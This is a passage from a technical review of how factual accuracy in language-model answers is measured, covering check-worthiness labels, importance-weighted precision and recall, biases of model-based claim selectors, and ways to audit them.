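The agreement figures are less impressive than they first look. The researchers relied on the 101 annotators, out of 405, who best matched three experts on hidden test sentences, and these 101 chose the wrong label only 5% of the time. But the researchers had picked them for agreeing with the experts, and the test included only sentences on which the experts agreed with each other. Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* that about 60% of the sentences in an earlier version of the data had to be discarded because annotators disagreed.

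Professional fact-checkers differ even more in which claims they choose. Gencheva and colleagues collected the claims that nine news and fact-checking outlets chose from the same four 2016 debates. Of 5,415 sentences, 880 were chosen by at least one outlet, but 492 of these were chosen by just one outlet each, and only one was chosen by all nine. Some of this disagreement has little to do with importance. The outlets followed their own editorial lines without trying to be exhaustive, and a journalist who has checked a claim once will usually ignore it when the candidate repeats it.

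CheckThat!, a series of research competitions, asked teams to rank sentences by how urgently someone should check them. The organisers handled disagreement about what to check in different ways. In 2019, systems had to imitate the choices of one organisation, FactCheck.org. Judging by the figures in *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021), about 2% of the debate sentences counted as check-worthy, a twelfth of ClaimBuster's share. For some of the 2021 data, annotators first answered several questions, including whether a text contained a verifiable claim, whether it was harmful and whether it was of general interest, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021). The final label therefore combined standards that can conflict.

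### Factcheck-Bench: from speeches to chatbot answers

Unlike a politician, who speaks to the general public, a chatbot answers one person, and *Factcheck-Bench* assumes that this person wants to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true. Its guidelines excluded opinions, facts as obvious as the sun rising in the east, and claims that nobody could check from public sources. Annotators judged 661 of 678 claims check-worthy. The other 17 were 16 opinions and one non-claim. Since the annotators excluded no factual claim for being obvious, "check-worthy" in this dataset means little more than "verifiable".

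The annotators also rated how important each claim was to the answer. They rated 419 claims as most important, 227 as intermediate and 32 as less important. The researchers conclude that users care about almost the whole answer. That may be true of these answers, which averaged 73 words, but the annotators were students and academics familiar with fact-checking, not the people who had asked the questions. The top label also covers 62% of the claims, so it does little to separate the central ones from the rest.

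The reliability of these ratings is hard to judge because annotators worked in pairs and discussed their differences until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often they disagreed at first. ChatGPT labeled the claims with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for a rule that calls everything a factual claim, but that test didn't include rating importance.

### Is importance too subjective to measure?

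In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) deliberately left importance out of the claim detector they built for Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. They argue that importance depends on context and changes over time. Claims about the EU, for example, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. They think fact-checkers should judge importance themselves. They also dropped the label "trivial", because one annotator may find "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial while another reads it as a claim about the law.

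Ni and colleagues agree and add two arguments. First, a climate scientist may think it self-evident that human-caused climate change is a severe threat, while a sceptic wants the claim checked, and one can't tell from the sentence alone who is right about whether it needs checking. Second, a model that has learned which claims were worth checking during the pandemic may fail to identify the ones that matter in the next crisis.

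Leaving out importance doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Full Fact's volunteers sorted sentences into seven categories with an alpha of only 0.46. When the researchers reduced these to "claim" and "not a claim", alpha was 0.53. It reached 0.70 only when they limited claims to statements about quantities and left out predictions and personal experience. Ni and colleagues' two experts, who judged only verifiability, reached a kappa of 0.69 on speeches and 0.58 on tweets about Covid. GPT-4's average kappa with the two experts on the speeches was 0.615.

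Importance still seems harder to judge. The most common error among ClaimBuster's best annotators was to call an unimportant factual claim check-worthy, even though such claims made up only a sixth of the test sentences they saw.

Counting every claim once is also a value judgement, because it treats Curie's birthplace as being as important as her Nobel Prize. It also weights topics by accident, because a topic that the extractor splits into four claims counts four times as much as one it leaves whole. The objections to weighting by importance come from work on political speech, where a sentence has millions of possible readers, whereas a chatbot's answer comes with a prompt that gives at least some idea of what the reader wants. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest that context, such as who made a claim and how controversial the topic is, could help to define check-worthiness. Explicit weights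 will always be debatable, but other people can see them and try different ones.

### Weighted precision

Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of claim *i*, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Weighted precision is

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This score is ordinary factual precision when all claims have equal weight. When every weight is 0 or 1, weighting is the same as selecting claims, because claims with a weight of 0 don't affect the score.

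The table applies four sets of invented weights to the earlier lists of six and ten claims from the Curie answer. In both lists, the only false claim is the one that dates Curie's chemistry prize.

| Weights | Six claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 83% | 90% |
| Career: 3 for a prize, 2 for a discovery, 1 for anything else | 75% | 85% |
| Early life: 3 for birthplace and birth year, 1 for anything else | 90% | 93% |
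| Prize dates: 1 for the two dated prizes, 0 for anything else | 50% | 50% |

The career weights seem reasonable for a short biography, and they lower the score for the six claims because the error is in one of the most important. But padding now raises the score by 10 points instead of 7, because two of the four easy claims are about prizes and have high weights. Importance weights therefore don't replace a filter for repetition such as Core, which weights claims by how informative they are.

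Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, use the same formula and illustrate it with a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gives their population as more than 18 million instead of more than 19 million. Another wrongly names the Han, who are the majority, but describes them accurately. Each answer has one false claim in four, so both have a factual precision of 75%. If the claim that answers the question has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, the first answer scores 83% and the second 50%.

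They take their actual weights from other models. Several strong models answer the same question, and a claim's weight rises with the number of these reference answers that contain it. This adapts Nenkova and Passonneau's method for summaries, and the evaluator doesn't have to rate each claim. But frequent claims aren't always important. Nearly every reference answer will include the fact that Curie was a scientist. Claims that many models repeat are also more likely to be true, so the weights may favour easy claims. False claims are also hard to weight, because good reference answers rarely contain them. The claim about the Han would presumably need the weight of the correct claim that it replaces.

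Ning and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between their weighted scores and human judgements. The *p*-value of 0.036 implies only about nine data points, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

### VitalErrors: getting the central claim wrong

The altered answer about Geronimo's tribe comes from VitalErrors, a test set that Wanner and colleagues built from 6,733 questions in six existing datasets. For 3,000 of these, one piece of information answers the question, as in "How many planets are in the solar system?" The others are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then wrote one version without the key information and another with that information falsified.

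GPT-4o also labelled each extracted claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. It was instructed to ignore whether the claims were true. If a selector rated doubtful claims lower, the score would miss errors it should catch. To measure recall, the model made a separate list of facts from source documents and labelled those as vital or okay.

The table shows the results for questions with a single answer.

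| Measure | Original | Key information deleted | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall, all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

FActScore hardly changes because an answer contained about 22 claims on average, so one additional false claim lowers the score by only 4 to 5 points. Only four or five of those claims were vital, so the same error lowers a score based on vital claims alone by more than 20 points. Deleting the key information barely changed precision, even on vital claims, but it cut recall of vital facts by almost half.

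The strictest measure, which flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim, caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. If a collection had equal numbers of each, a third of the flagged answers would be originals. Some of these may contain real errors, while others may have been flagged because the verifier made a mistake or the sources were incomplete.

Importance labels help much less with open-ended questions. When GPT-4o falsified the key information in answers to these questions, precision fell from 82.7% to 75.4% on vital claims and from 83.6% to 78.8% on all claims. A biography has no single central fact, and Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their achievements or birthplace. GPT-4o labeled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital.

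The labels also depend on what else is in the answer. In a reply about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o rated the claim that the song was released in 1987 as less important, but raised it to "okay" when the songwriters' names were missing. GPT-4o chose both what to falsify and what to call vital, so the experiment shows that its two judgements are fairly consistent, but not that readers would share them. Wanner and colleagues tried giving each claim a slightly lower weight than the one ranked above it, but they consider this too strong an assumption in most cases and leave open where numerical weights should come from.

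### Recall of the facts that matter

F1@K gives full recall for any *K* supported claims. *Beyond Precision* instead measures whether an answer contains particular facts, and how important those facts are. The method has five steps:

1. A search program retrieves documents on the question from Wikipedia or Google.
2. A language model extracts facts from them passage by passage, and a program merges the duplicates.
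3. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (*r*) and for salience (*s*), meaning how central the fact is to the topic.
4. A program ranks the facts by importance and keeps either a fixed number or all those above a threshold.
5. A model decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each remaining fact.

The importance of a fact *f*, and the recall weighted by it, are

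$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad R_w = \frac{\sum_f \text{imp}(f)\, c_f}{\sum_f \text{imp}(f)}$$

where *c<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if the answer covers the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and α and β set the balance between the two ratings.

Suppose the list for Curie has four facts, with both α and β equal to 1. The discovery of polonium and the 1911 chemistry prize each get 5 for both relevance and salience, so each has an importance of 2. Her birth in Warsaw gets 4 for relevance and 2 for salience, for an importance of 1, and her daughter's Nobel Prize gets 2 for both, for an importance of 0.5. The answer covers polonium and Warsaw but has the wrong date for the chemistry prize and doesn't mention the daughter. Unweighted recall is 2 of 4, or 50%, and weighted recall is 3 of 5.5, or 55%. The wrong date lowers both the answer's recall and its precision.

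The researchers tested six models, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all now dated. They used the 183 biography subjects from FActScore, 200 prompts from LongFact and 200 from LongForm, a set of prompts that a model wrote to fit existing documents. In the ranges below, every fact has equal weight.

| Prompts | Factual precision | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6–14% | 3–11% |
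| LongFact | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm | 20–33% | 4–9% |

They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true of the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Longer answers did not reliably prevent missing facts. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims for every fact on the list and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but also the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with about five claims per fact, and it had the highest precision.

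The verifier could check claims only against the retrieved documents, and the largest group of claims was those that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, so a precision of 14% doesn't mean that 86% of the claims in a biography were false. Recall may be low partly because the extraction prompt asks for facts that are "specific and unique" or that describe something unusual about the topic. An ordinary biography can reasonably leave many of those out.

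To study importance, the researchers compared recall for the top fact, the top five and the full list. Models covered the most important facts more reliably than the rest. Ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall as the combined score for the top fact, and ranking by relevance alone did so for the full list. The two ratings are hard to tell apart because the rating prompt defines salience as importance "for answering the query", which is close to relevance. Higher recall also doesn't prove that a ranking is better, since the ranking may put the facts that models mention most often first.

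## Biases of a language model as selector

A prompt can tell a language model to keep only verifiable, relevant or important claims. The model's choices may still depend on things the prompt doesn't mention, such as how familiar a claim is or where it appears in the answer. These influences distort the reported error rate only if they make the model pick false claims more or less often than true ones.

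### When selection changes the error rate

Suppose an answer has *n* claims. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if claim *i* is false and 0 if it is true, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the selector picks it. On average the selector picks Σ*s<sub>i</sub>* claims, of which Σ*s<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>* are false. The expected error rate among the selected claims is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i e_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \bar{e} + \frac{\text{Cov}(s,e)}{\bar{s}}$$

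where a bar means the average over all *n* claims, so $\bar{e}$ is the true error rate. The covariance, Cov(*s*, *e*), is the average of *s<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>* minus $\bar{s}\,\bar{e}$. It is negative if the selector tends to avoid false claims, positive if it tends to pick them, and zero if its choices have nothing to do with truth. The result is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of two averages, which matters only when the selector picks very few claims.

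Take an answer with 40 claims, 8 of them false, and a selector that is twice as likely to pick a true claim as a false one:

| | Claims | Chance of selection | Expected number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 32 | 0.50 | 16 |
| False | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| All | 40 | 0.45 | 18 |

About 2 of the 18 selected claims are false, so the evaluator reports a false-claim rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 2/40 − 0.45 × 0.2 = −0.04 and 0.2 − 0.04/0.45 is about 0.11.

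The error rate depends on how likely the selector is to pick a false claim relative to a true one, not on how many claims it omits. Here a false claim is half as likely to be picked, so the ratio of false to true claims falls by half, from 1:4 to 1:8. If the selector had picked every claim with probability 0.45, it would have omitted just as many on average, but the expected error rate would have been 20%. If it had kept all 32 true claims and 4 of the 8 false ones, it would have omitted only four claims, but the error rate would still be 11%.

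A selector can produce this bias even if it cannot detect which claims are false. Suppose the same answer has 20 claims about well-known facts, one of them false, and 20 about obscure facts, seven of them false. If the selector picks each well-known claim with probability 0.7 and each obscure one with probability 0.2, it again selects 18 claims on average, of which 2.1 are false. The reported rate of false claims is about 12%, almost the same as before.

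A selector with high coverage can still be biased, but the bias can distort the reported error rate less. Suppose eight of an answer's 40 claims are false. If the selector picks 18 claims, it could include none of the false ones or all eight, so the reported rate could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. If it picks 36, it must include at least four false ones, so the rate has to be between 11% and 22%. Claimify had much higher coverage than VeriScore in the GPT-4o tests, so it leaves less room for bias.

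If the bias is equally strong for every language model under evaluation, the scores shift but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the bias differs between models. For example, if one model has a true error rate of 20% and the selector is half as likely to pick a false claim as a true one from its answers, its measured error rate will be about 11%. It will then look better than a model with a true error rate of 15% whose claims are selected without bias.

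Unbiased omission is also harmless only when the evaluator wants an error rate. The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* flags a whole answer if, for any one claim, the best contradicting passage scores at least as high as the best supporting one. If an answer contains a single false claim and the selector picks each claim with probability 0.45, the detector will miss the error at least 55% of the time. *Peerify* treats unextracted claims as only a loss of coverage, and badly worded claims as the real threat to the verdicts. When the goal is an error rate, that view is right only if the missing claims are as accurate as the rest, and the number of missing claims does not show whether they are.

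### What researchers have measured

To test a selector directly, a researcher would label every claim in a set of answers as true or false, run the selector, and compare how often it picks each kind. No published study seems to have done this with a language model as the selector. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as paraphrasing, summarising and searching long documents.

| Possible bias | Likely effect on the reported error rate | Evidence |
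|---|---|---|
| Preference for prominent or familiar claims | Lower | Conjecture |
| Neglect of parts of a long text | Lower if the selector favours the opening, otherwise unclear | Inferred from search and list tasks; omission in long texts measured |
| Exclusion of ambiguous sentences | Small, direction unclear | Frequency measured, effect conjectured |
| Silent correction of errors | Lower | Inferred from rewriting tasks, where it is rare |
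| Loss of hedges | Higher | Measured in rewriting, inferred for extraction |
| Favour towards the selector's own model family | Unclear | Inferred from models used as judges |
| Sensitivity to the prompt | Either way | Measured for claim lists and scores, not for true against false claims |

### Familiarity and position

A selector that must choose the main claims will presumably prefer well-known facts, though this is a conjecture. The FActScore biographies showed that language models get such facts right more often. The nearest evidence for the preference concerns verification. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models generally judged true claims correctly more often than false ones, and attributed this to true claims being more common in training data. But a model that tended to answer "true" would give the same result, so this is weak evidence even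 that familiarity affects verdicts.

The prompt could also bias the reported error rate upward. If it asks for the claims that most need checking, the model may pick surprising ones, which are more likely to be false. Extractors that go through an answer sentence by sentence leave less room for bias in either direction.

More is known about position bias. Language models often use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end, an effect called "lost in the middle". According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the pattern varies, and some models favour the beginning while others favour the end. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip in the middle vanishes once the input fills more than half of the context window, the most text a model can take in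 at once. A single answer rarely comes close to that length, so this exception seldom applies when a model selects claims from one answer.

In those studies the model had to find information. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) tested something closer to claim selection by having models pick promising materials from a list. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the entire list at once, it picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 places. Gemma 4 31B picked from more of the list but still favoured certain stretches. Both patterns were much weaker when the models chose from small batches, so using small batches seems a sensible precaution when asking a model to pick the important claims from a long list.

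Length also affects extraction. *ATOM* (2025), which presents a method for building databases of facts from text, tested five models on increasingly long inputs made by joining paragraphs. The share of facts extracted fell with length for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which maintained its share for plain facts but not for a more structured format. The share stayed above 80% for inputs under 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Models can also omit claims because their output stops early. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which examines the promises companies make when they first sell shares to the public, lists this "truncated generation" as one of eight types of extraction error. The missing claims will usually be those from the end of the text.

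A selector that picks too few claims from the end of an answer probably lowers the reported error rate, since Min and colleagues found that biographies got less accurate as they went on. Suppose 10% of the claims in the first half of an answer are false and 30% in the second, and the selector picks twice as many from the first. The reported rate is then about 17% instead of 20%. Picking too few claims from only the middle could have almost no effect on the rate.

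### Ambiguous, corrected and overconfident claims

A model may well write more vaguely when it doesn't know the facts, so the ambiguous sentences that Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify excludes may well be less accurate than average. Nobody has checked this, but the small number of exclusions limits the effect. At Claimify's exclusion rate of 3.2% with GPT-4o, an answer set with 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, would lose about 32. The reported share of false claims would be between 17.4%, if all 32 were false, and 20.7%, if all were true. The risk is greater when comparing models, because a model that writes vaguely will lose more claims than one that writes specifically.

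Silent correction and the loss of hedges alter the claims themselves, so they change *e<sub>i</sub>* instead of *s<sub>i</sub>*, and a perfectly even selection doesn't protect against them. If the extractor keeps all 40 claims in the example but corrects one of the 8 false ones, the error rate falls from 20% to 17.5%. If instead it turns two cautious, true statements into confident, false ones, the error rate rises to 25%.

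Correction seems to be rare, at least in larger models. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Each item came in a true version, a false version with wrong names or dates, and a fictional version. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful the sentences were to the data on a scale from 1 to 5. False inputs scored only 0.05 lower than true ones, the same drop as if about one sentence in 80 had fallen from 5 to 1. Large models scored 4.92 on inputs they had classified as false and 4.94 on those they had classified as true.

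Models still corrected some false values. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) also reports that routine tasks suppress correction. It hides false premises in ordinary requests, such as one to summarise the educational philosophy of "Stanford University's current president, Elon Musk". This suppression is bad for users but good for claim extraction, which is also a routine task.

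The evidence on hedges is more worrying. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, then had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs on average, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it. In one case, a model turned a possible explanation for a chest X-ray finding into a definite one. People agreed poorly on such judgements (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

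Two of their results are relevant to setting up an extractor. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word, to make results repeatable, but this setting increased the distortion. Repeated paraphrasing also increased it in medical text, where a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A pipeline that rewrites a sentence at several stages may have the same problem, although no one seems to have tested that.

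Models also drop details that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B generalised too broadly in 26–73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people.

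Extraction stays closer to the text than summarising does, so it should do less damage. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) examined 802 claims that a small trained model had extracted from descriptions of research grants. Only about 2.6% contained any error, and overconfidence was just one of five kinds of error. But some prompts encourage overconfidence. The prompt in *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, tells the model to "present claims as clear, verifiable facts", which leaves little room for qualifiers such as "may" or "according to the manufacturer".

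### The selector's own family and the prompt

Studies of language models as judges have found that they tend to favour their own answers. A selector might likewise favour claims from its own model family, but this is an inference, and the effect on the error rate isn't obvious. If GPT-5 kept more of GPT-5's true and false claims in equal proportion, the rate wouldn't change. A more plausible danger is that models from one family share the same errors, so the selector would treat a false claim as common knowledge and skip it.

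In *CLAIMDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write claims about large databases, so as a precaution they kept all OpenAI models out of the panel that filtered the claims. The panel used models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral instead. They discarded a claim if any of the three flagged it, which removed about 14% of the total. In a test on 150 hand-labelled claims, the panel caught all four bad ones, but a panel that misses a third of bad claims would also catch all four about 20% of the time.

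A related problem arises when one of the models being compared also supplied the reference. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 of the extractors in *Peerify*, but it had also written the reference claims. *Peerify* calls that score an upper bound and uses o4-mini for a fair comparison.

Wanner and colleagues' comparison of splitting methods showed that the prompt affects which claims a model extracts. Nobody seems to have measured whether one wording favours true claims more than another. The extracted claims can vary even with a fixed prompt. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If this variation is random, it adds noise to the score for a single answer but largely averages out over many.

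### How many claims different models extract

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, gave six models the same Arabic articles and asked each for a list of factual claims. Each model then checked which of its own claims were preserved in five models' summaries of the articles. The last column shows the average share of claims preserved.

| Extractor | Average number of claims | Range | Claims preserved in the summaries |
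|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.44 | 9–72 | 14.4% |
| Llama 70B | 15.91 | 10–26 | 23.3% |
| Jais 70B | 15.78 | 5–29 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 15.75 | 10–24 | 36.6% |
| ALLaM | 15.65 | 8–35 | 79.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 13.95 | 8–22 | 29.0% |

GPT-4o listed 61% more claims than Gemma from the same text. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that such differences affect the last column, because a summary can more easily preserve a few broad claims than many narrow ones. That may explain GPT-4o's low figure, but not the middle four rows, where the counts are almost equal and the shares range from 23% to 80%. Those models must have chosen different claims or judged them by different standards, and the experiment can't show which.

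The ranking of the summaries varied less between extractors than the scores did. All six extractors put Jais's summaries last, and five put ALLaM's first. Alotaibi and colleagues also report that models rated their own summaries more highly, but the rankings don't support this. Four models judged their own summaries, and in each case at least one other judge ranked those summaries at least as high.

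A count of extracted claims doesn't show which claims the extractor missed. Finding those requires a comparison with a list made by people, which *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* includes for several recent models. Gemma 4 31B found between 58% and 92% of the human annotators' claims, depending on the type of claim, and GPT-6 Luna found between 45% and 80%. GPT-oss 20B found at most 35% of any type, and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B at most 20%. The share of promises that companies had kept also varied by type, from 41% to 64% as judged by Gemma. Both conditions for a biased score are met when an extractor finds some types of claim more easily than others and some types are more reliable than others.

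A model can extract many claims but do poorly at making each one understandable on its own. Gemma extracted 2,464 claims from the peer reviews in *Peerify* and found 76% of the reference claims, but it scored 0.33 for making claims standalone, compared with 0.52 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

### Planting errors

An evaluator can audit a selector by changing one detail in each of a set of accurate answers to make it false, then running the selector on both versions to see which claims it sends to the verifier. Suppose it picks the relevant claim from 150 of 200 original answers but from only 120 of the altered ones. False claims are then 80% as likely to be selected as true ones, so an actual error rate of 20% would be measured as about 17%. Testing only the altered answers would show that the selector misses 40% of the errors, but not whether it misses true claims just as often.

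The closest thing to such a test comes from medicine. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert one error into each of 300 medical statements, for example by swapping a term or inventing a survival time. They then checked whether the pieces that different detectors extract overlapped with the error. Splitting the text into clauses with simple rules captured 99.7% of the 295 usable errors. A more elaborate program that extracts triples (a subject, a relation and an object) captured 59.3% overall, and only 44% of the errors in which the relation was wrong.

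The detector that used the triple extractor still ranked second of five at identifying which answers contained an error, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the omissions. But this extractor recognises medical terms rather than using a language model to choose claims. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much of the correct text it captured, so their result shows that the extractor omitted text but not whether the omissions were biased.

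A variant of the test checks whether the extracted claim changes when the text does. *AnomalyJev* (2026), which evaluates written explanations of defects in images, rewrote explanations to name a different type of defect. The main extractor's output reflected every change. The output of a version trained differently reflected only 20% of them, but 85% of changes to a defect's location. For the Curie answer, an evaluator could change 1912 to 1913 and check that the extracted date changes too.

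Randomly planted errors can't be used to detect a preference for familiar claims, because they fall on familiar and obscure facts alike, while a model's own errors cluster among the obscure ones. They are most useful for detecting silent correction and other effects of a claim being false. Letting a model do the checking would also be unwise. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from publications and asked a model to review the data. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, missed every swapped row and column, and cited pages for text that did not appear on them.

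### Human-labelled samples and swapped selectors

People can audit the claims a selector outputs or the ones it omits, but auditing omissions takes far more work. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 of the claims VeriScore output and agreed that 24 weren't claims. The team also checked a model that filtered claims for relevance. The model was correct on 99% of the claims it kept, but 45% of its removals were mistakes. Song and colleagues had found about the same share of mistaken removals for SAFE's relevance check two years earlier. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports a similar inspection of 50 lists of medical claims, of which 12 split a fact too finely, 8 merged several facts and 3 contained an invented claim.

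To find the claims a selector omits, someone has to list the claims in the text independently. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a study of tweets about US elections and the football World Cup, an annotator wrote out the claims in a sample, and the researchers measured how many the model had also found. To test for bias this way, an evaluator would also need to verify every claim on the annotator's list and compare the selector's recall for true and false claims.

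Such a test needs a large sample. Suppose the human list has 400 claims, 80 of them false, and the selector finds 75% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the audit would reveal a bias but give only a rough idea of its size. With only 40 claims, a gap this large could not be distinguished from chance.

Human labels contain errors too. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector missed 2,524 of 10,066 passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 sorted these misses by cause and attributed 64% to annotator mistakes. If that is right and the other labels are correct, the detector found about 89% of the real hallucinations instead of 75%. GPT-5.4's classification could also be wrong, so an auditor should have a second person review the disagreements before attributing them to the selector.

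Replacing the selecting model with one from another family takes less work. The evaluator keeps the answers, evidence and verifier the same, and compares the scores and the ranking. Running the first selector twice beforehand shows how much the results vary by chance. Kochelka and colleagues swapped the judge rather than a selector, and found that the apparent effect of false inputs on the same sentences was three to four times as large with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Kimi K3. They would have drawn a different conclusion had they used DeepSeek alone. Agreement between two selectors is less informative than disagreement, because both may have the same bias.

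### Estimating what two extractors both missed

An evaluator can also estimate the number of missing claims from two extractors, without a human list. Suppose the first finds 30 claims in an answer, the second finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The second extractor found 20 of the first one's 30, so it seems to capture two thirds of what there is to find. If its 24 claims are two thirds of the total, the total is 36:

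$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{20} = 36$$

Together, the two lists contain 34 different claims, so about two are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the number of animals they catch twice.

The calculation assumes that a claim the first extractor misses is no harder than any other for the second to find. Suppose the answer really has 45 claims, and neither extractor can find nine of them, perhaps because both overlook what a sentence only implies. The two lists stay exactly the same, so the estimate is still 36, but 11 claims are missing instead of two. If *a* and *b* are the two extractors' chances of finding a given claim, then approximately

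$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{\bar{a}\,\bar{b}}{\bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \text{Cov}(a,b)}$$

and a positive covariance, which is what shared blind spots produce, makes the estimate too low. In the example, the averages are 30/45 and 24/45, their product is 0.356, the covariance is 0.089, and 45 × 0.356/0.444 gives 36.

Language models probably share blind spots. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-oss 20B and two Nemotron models found very different numbers of company promises, but all five did worst on the same type of promise. Pairing a language model with a different kind of extractor, such as a rule-based clause splitter, should reduce the problem. The estimate can also be too high if the two extractors word or split the same claim differently and the evaluator fails to match the two versions. With only 16 recognised matches instead of 20, the estimate would be 45.

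An evaluator who has verdicts on the extracted claims can estimate the number of true and false claims separately. Suppose 4 of the 30 claims in the first list and 3 of the 24 in the second are false, with 2 false claims appearing in both. That suggests 6 false claims in all and about 30 true ones, for an error rate of 17%, whereas the first list alone gives 13%. These counts are too small to give a reliable estimate for one answer, so the evaluator would have to pool many answers. If both extractors tend to overlook obscure claims, where errors are most common, even the corrected rate will be too low.

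## Selecting by fixed rules

A language model used to select claims for checking may select different ones from the same answer on two runs, and it is hard to find out which kinds of claims it tends to select. An evaluator can avoid both problems by writing a rule in advance, such as "check every date", and applying it to every answer. Nobody then has to judge which claims are important. But the evaluator never checks claims the rule doesn't cover.

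### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Plain text | Names of people, places and organisations | False statements that contain no name |
| Numbers and dates | Plain text | Every figure and date | Errors expressed in words, such as "most" or "soon afterwards" |
| Citations | Text with references | Sentences with a reference, or the references themselves | Whatever the writer left uncited |
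| Triples | A sentence | A subject, a relation and an object | Conditions and other details that don't fit the three slots |
| Grammatical links | A parsed sentence | Pairs of words and the relation between them | Connections between sentences, and anything the parser gets wrong |

A search for digits finds most numbers. For names, evaluators normally use a named-entity recogniser, a small trained program that marks names and sorts them into categories such as person or place. It can make mistakes, but it marks names regardless of their importance.

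The citation rule depends most on how the answer was written. It would select nothing from the Curie answer, which has no references, and a model could improve its score by citing only its safest statements. HalluHard limits this problem by requiring citations. Even then, if the rule extracts only the reference, a checker can confirm that the cited work exists but not that it supports the sentence.

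Names and dates have a similar weakness, because a date such as "1912" is neither true nor false without an event attached. Finding the same date in the evidence doesn't show that the claim is true. In *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) show a computer-written summary that gave the actor Peter Duryea's birth year as 1907, which is his father's birth year in the source text.

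### Relation triples in summarisation research

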